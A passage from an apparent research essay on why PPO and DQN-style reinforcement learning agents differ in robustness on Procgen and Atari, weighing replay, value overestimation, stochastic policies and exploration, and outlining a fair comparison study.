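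Hafner and colleagues warn that public versions of PPO vary substantially in performance. They therefore chose a well-regarded one, tuned its learning rate, batch size and exploration bonus, and checked it against the highly tuned PPO results published for Procgen. Their version matched or slightly exceeded those results overall, even though it used a lower discount factor and learning rate than Cobbe's PPO. They ran only one agent per Procgen game, so the match is weak evidence about performance on individual games.

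Similar averages are also weak evidence that two agents behave alike. PPO and the 2026 Q-learning agent average 0.33 and 0.34, but in Dodgeball one earns 2.2 and the other 16.0. A baseline checked only on its average could be much too weak in the game where a new method appears to win.

### What could cause a real difference

Some differences between the families may remain once the settings are equal. Four explanations have at least some support, and they make different predictions.

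#### Replay

PPO discards each batch of experience after using it a few times, while DQN-style agents store experience in a replay memory and reuse it for longer. Beylier and colleagues suspected that this memory lets rare but informative events, such as particular arrangements of bricks, influence training many times. They tested this by training DQN and QR-DQN in Breakout with replay memories of 100, 1,000, 100,000 and a million transitions.

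With the two larger replay memories, the bricks' share of influence rose from around 25 percent to around 60 percent. With the smaller ones, it stayed close to the level in A2C and PPO, and DQN agents also coped better with the recoloured bricks. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between algorithms, because only the memory size changed. However, each result averages only three agents. The effect was also weaker in QR-DQN, so replay is probably not the only cause there.

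An agent can learn Procgen's varied levels from replayed experience. DreamerV3 trains on a replay buffer of up to five million transitions. After 50 million steps on unlimited hard levels, it outperformed Rainbow and matched a tuned version of phasic policy gradient, the extension of PPO that won the 2020 competition. But DreamerV3 also has a learned model of the game and a much larger network, so its results don't show that replay is harmless in an ordinary DQN agent.

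#### Overestimated values

A DQN-style agent uses the highest of its action-value estimates as part of its training target, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. If all 15 actions in a Procgen game are truly worth 1.0, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate will average about 1.17. Training then copies part of that error into the estimated value of the previous action. PPO avoids this bias because it never takes a maximum over estimated action values.

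*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* describes a further loop. Suppose an agent fires and scores a point. The update raises the value of firing in that picture, and because the next picture looks almost the same, it raises the value of firing there too. The next target is then more likely to use the inflated value of firing, which raises the first value again. If this continues, the estimate approaches

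$$\frac{r}{1-\gamma}$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$ the discount factor. With a reward of 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the limit is 100, even if firing earns only a single point.

To break the loop, the paper's agent bars the training target from using the same action again after a positive reward. It also uses one network to choose the next action and another to estimate its value, so that an overestimate in one is less likely to inflate the target.

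The rule clearly improved scores in the Atari game Alien. It made less difference in Amidar, BankHeist and Breakout, and in some cases agents without it did slightly better. These tests used Atari's low-data setting of 100,000 steps, where agents reuse their experience heavily. The results suggest that overestimation hurts DQN-style agents in some games, but they don't establish that it explains Rainbow's instability on Procgen. Cobbe and colleagues blamed noisy gradients for that instability, and Rainbow's improvement with more workers fits their explanation.

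#### Random policies

Oikarinen and colleagues attribute A3C's resistance to weak pixel attacks to sampling actions during training, which gives an agent practice in recovering from bad moves. The same explanation could apply to PPO. Sampling during testing can also free an agent that is stuck.

PPO's practice during training and its ability to sample actions during a test are separate advantages. If PPO remains more robust when it always takes its most probable action, the training probably helped. If its advantage disappears, the benefit came from sampling at test time, and a DQN agent might gain some of it by choosing at random among actions with similar values.

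#### Exploration

The two families also explore differently. With ε at 0.05, a DQN agent makes a random move once in 20 steps, so five random moves in a row occur about once in three million attempts. A PPO agent that still gives an unusual direction a probability of 0.2 will follow it for five steps about once in 3,100 attempts. In a maze, the PPO agent is therefore more likely to enter a corridor that seems unpromising, and what it finds there may help it on new levels.

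PPO earned no reward in 200 million steps when Cobbe and colleagues trained it on a single very hard level, so sampling actions does not fully solve exploration. Better exploration also would not necessarily give PPO an advantage in every game. The Q-learning agent did far better than PPO on Dodgeball and StarPilot, which reward the player often. To isolate the effect of exploration, a researcher would vary it during training and then test every agent with the same rule for choosing actions.

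Of the four, replay has the best direct evidence for a difference in robustness, but that evidence comes from one game. Support for the other three comes mainly from arguments about how the algorithms work or from experiments that measured something else.

### A fair comparison

A fair comparison would run a PPO-style and a DQN-style algorithm with each of two encoders on both suites, for a total of eight combinations. If PPO is more robust with both encoders and on both suites, the learning rule is a good explanation. If its advantage appears only on Procgen or only with the IMPALA encoder, a claim about PPO in general would be wrong.

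Both algorithms should train for the same number of decisions, rather than the same number of frames. Each should also get the same number of tuning attempts, on games or levels outside the final test, and the tunable settings should include the discount factor. Using identical settings would be simpler but unfair, because a learning rate that suits one algorithm may ruin the other's performance. Both should use the same reward conversion.

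Researchers should decide in advance which checkpoint to test, then run every agent under both action rules. They should use the same test levels for all agents and measure a random agent's score on those levels. Reporting the scores before and after the change separately would prevent a weak agent from looking robust because its original score was too low to fall much.

A study should also apply one kind of change to both algorithms before it moves on to another, because an unseen Procgen level and a recoloured Atari game make different demands. Researchers can recolour objects or use small pixel attacks on both suites. Unseen levels suit Procgen, and sticky actions are a standard option only in Atari, though researchers could add them to Procgen.

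Training five PPO agents on each of Procgen's 16 games at the easy setting with the standard encoder would take about 240 GPU hours, based on the published time of three GPU hours per run. Adding the DQN-style agents, the second encoder and the Atari games would multiply that several times, before any tuning. A smaller study could start with Breakout and Maze, where existing results suggest specific causes. It could train PPO and QR-DQN with the same encoder, vary the size of QR-DQN's replay buffer, and test every agent both when it samples its actions and when it always takes its top-ranked action.
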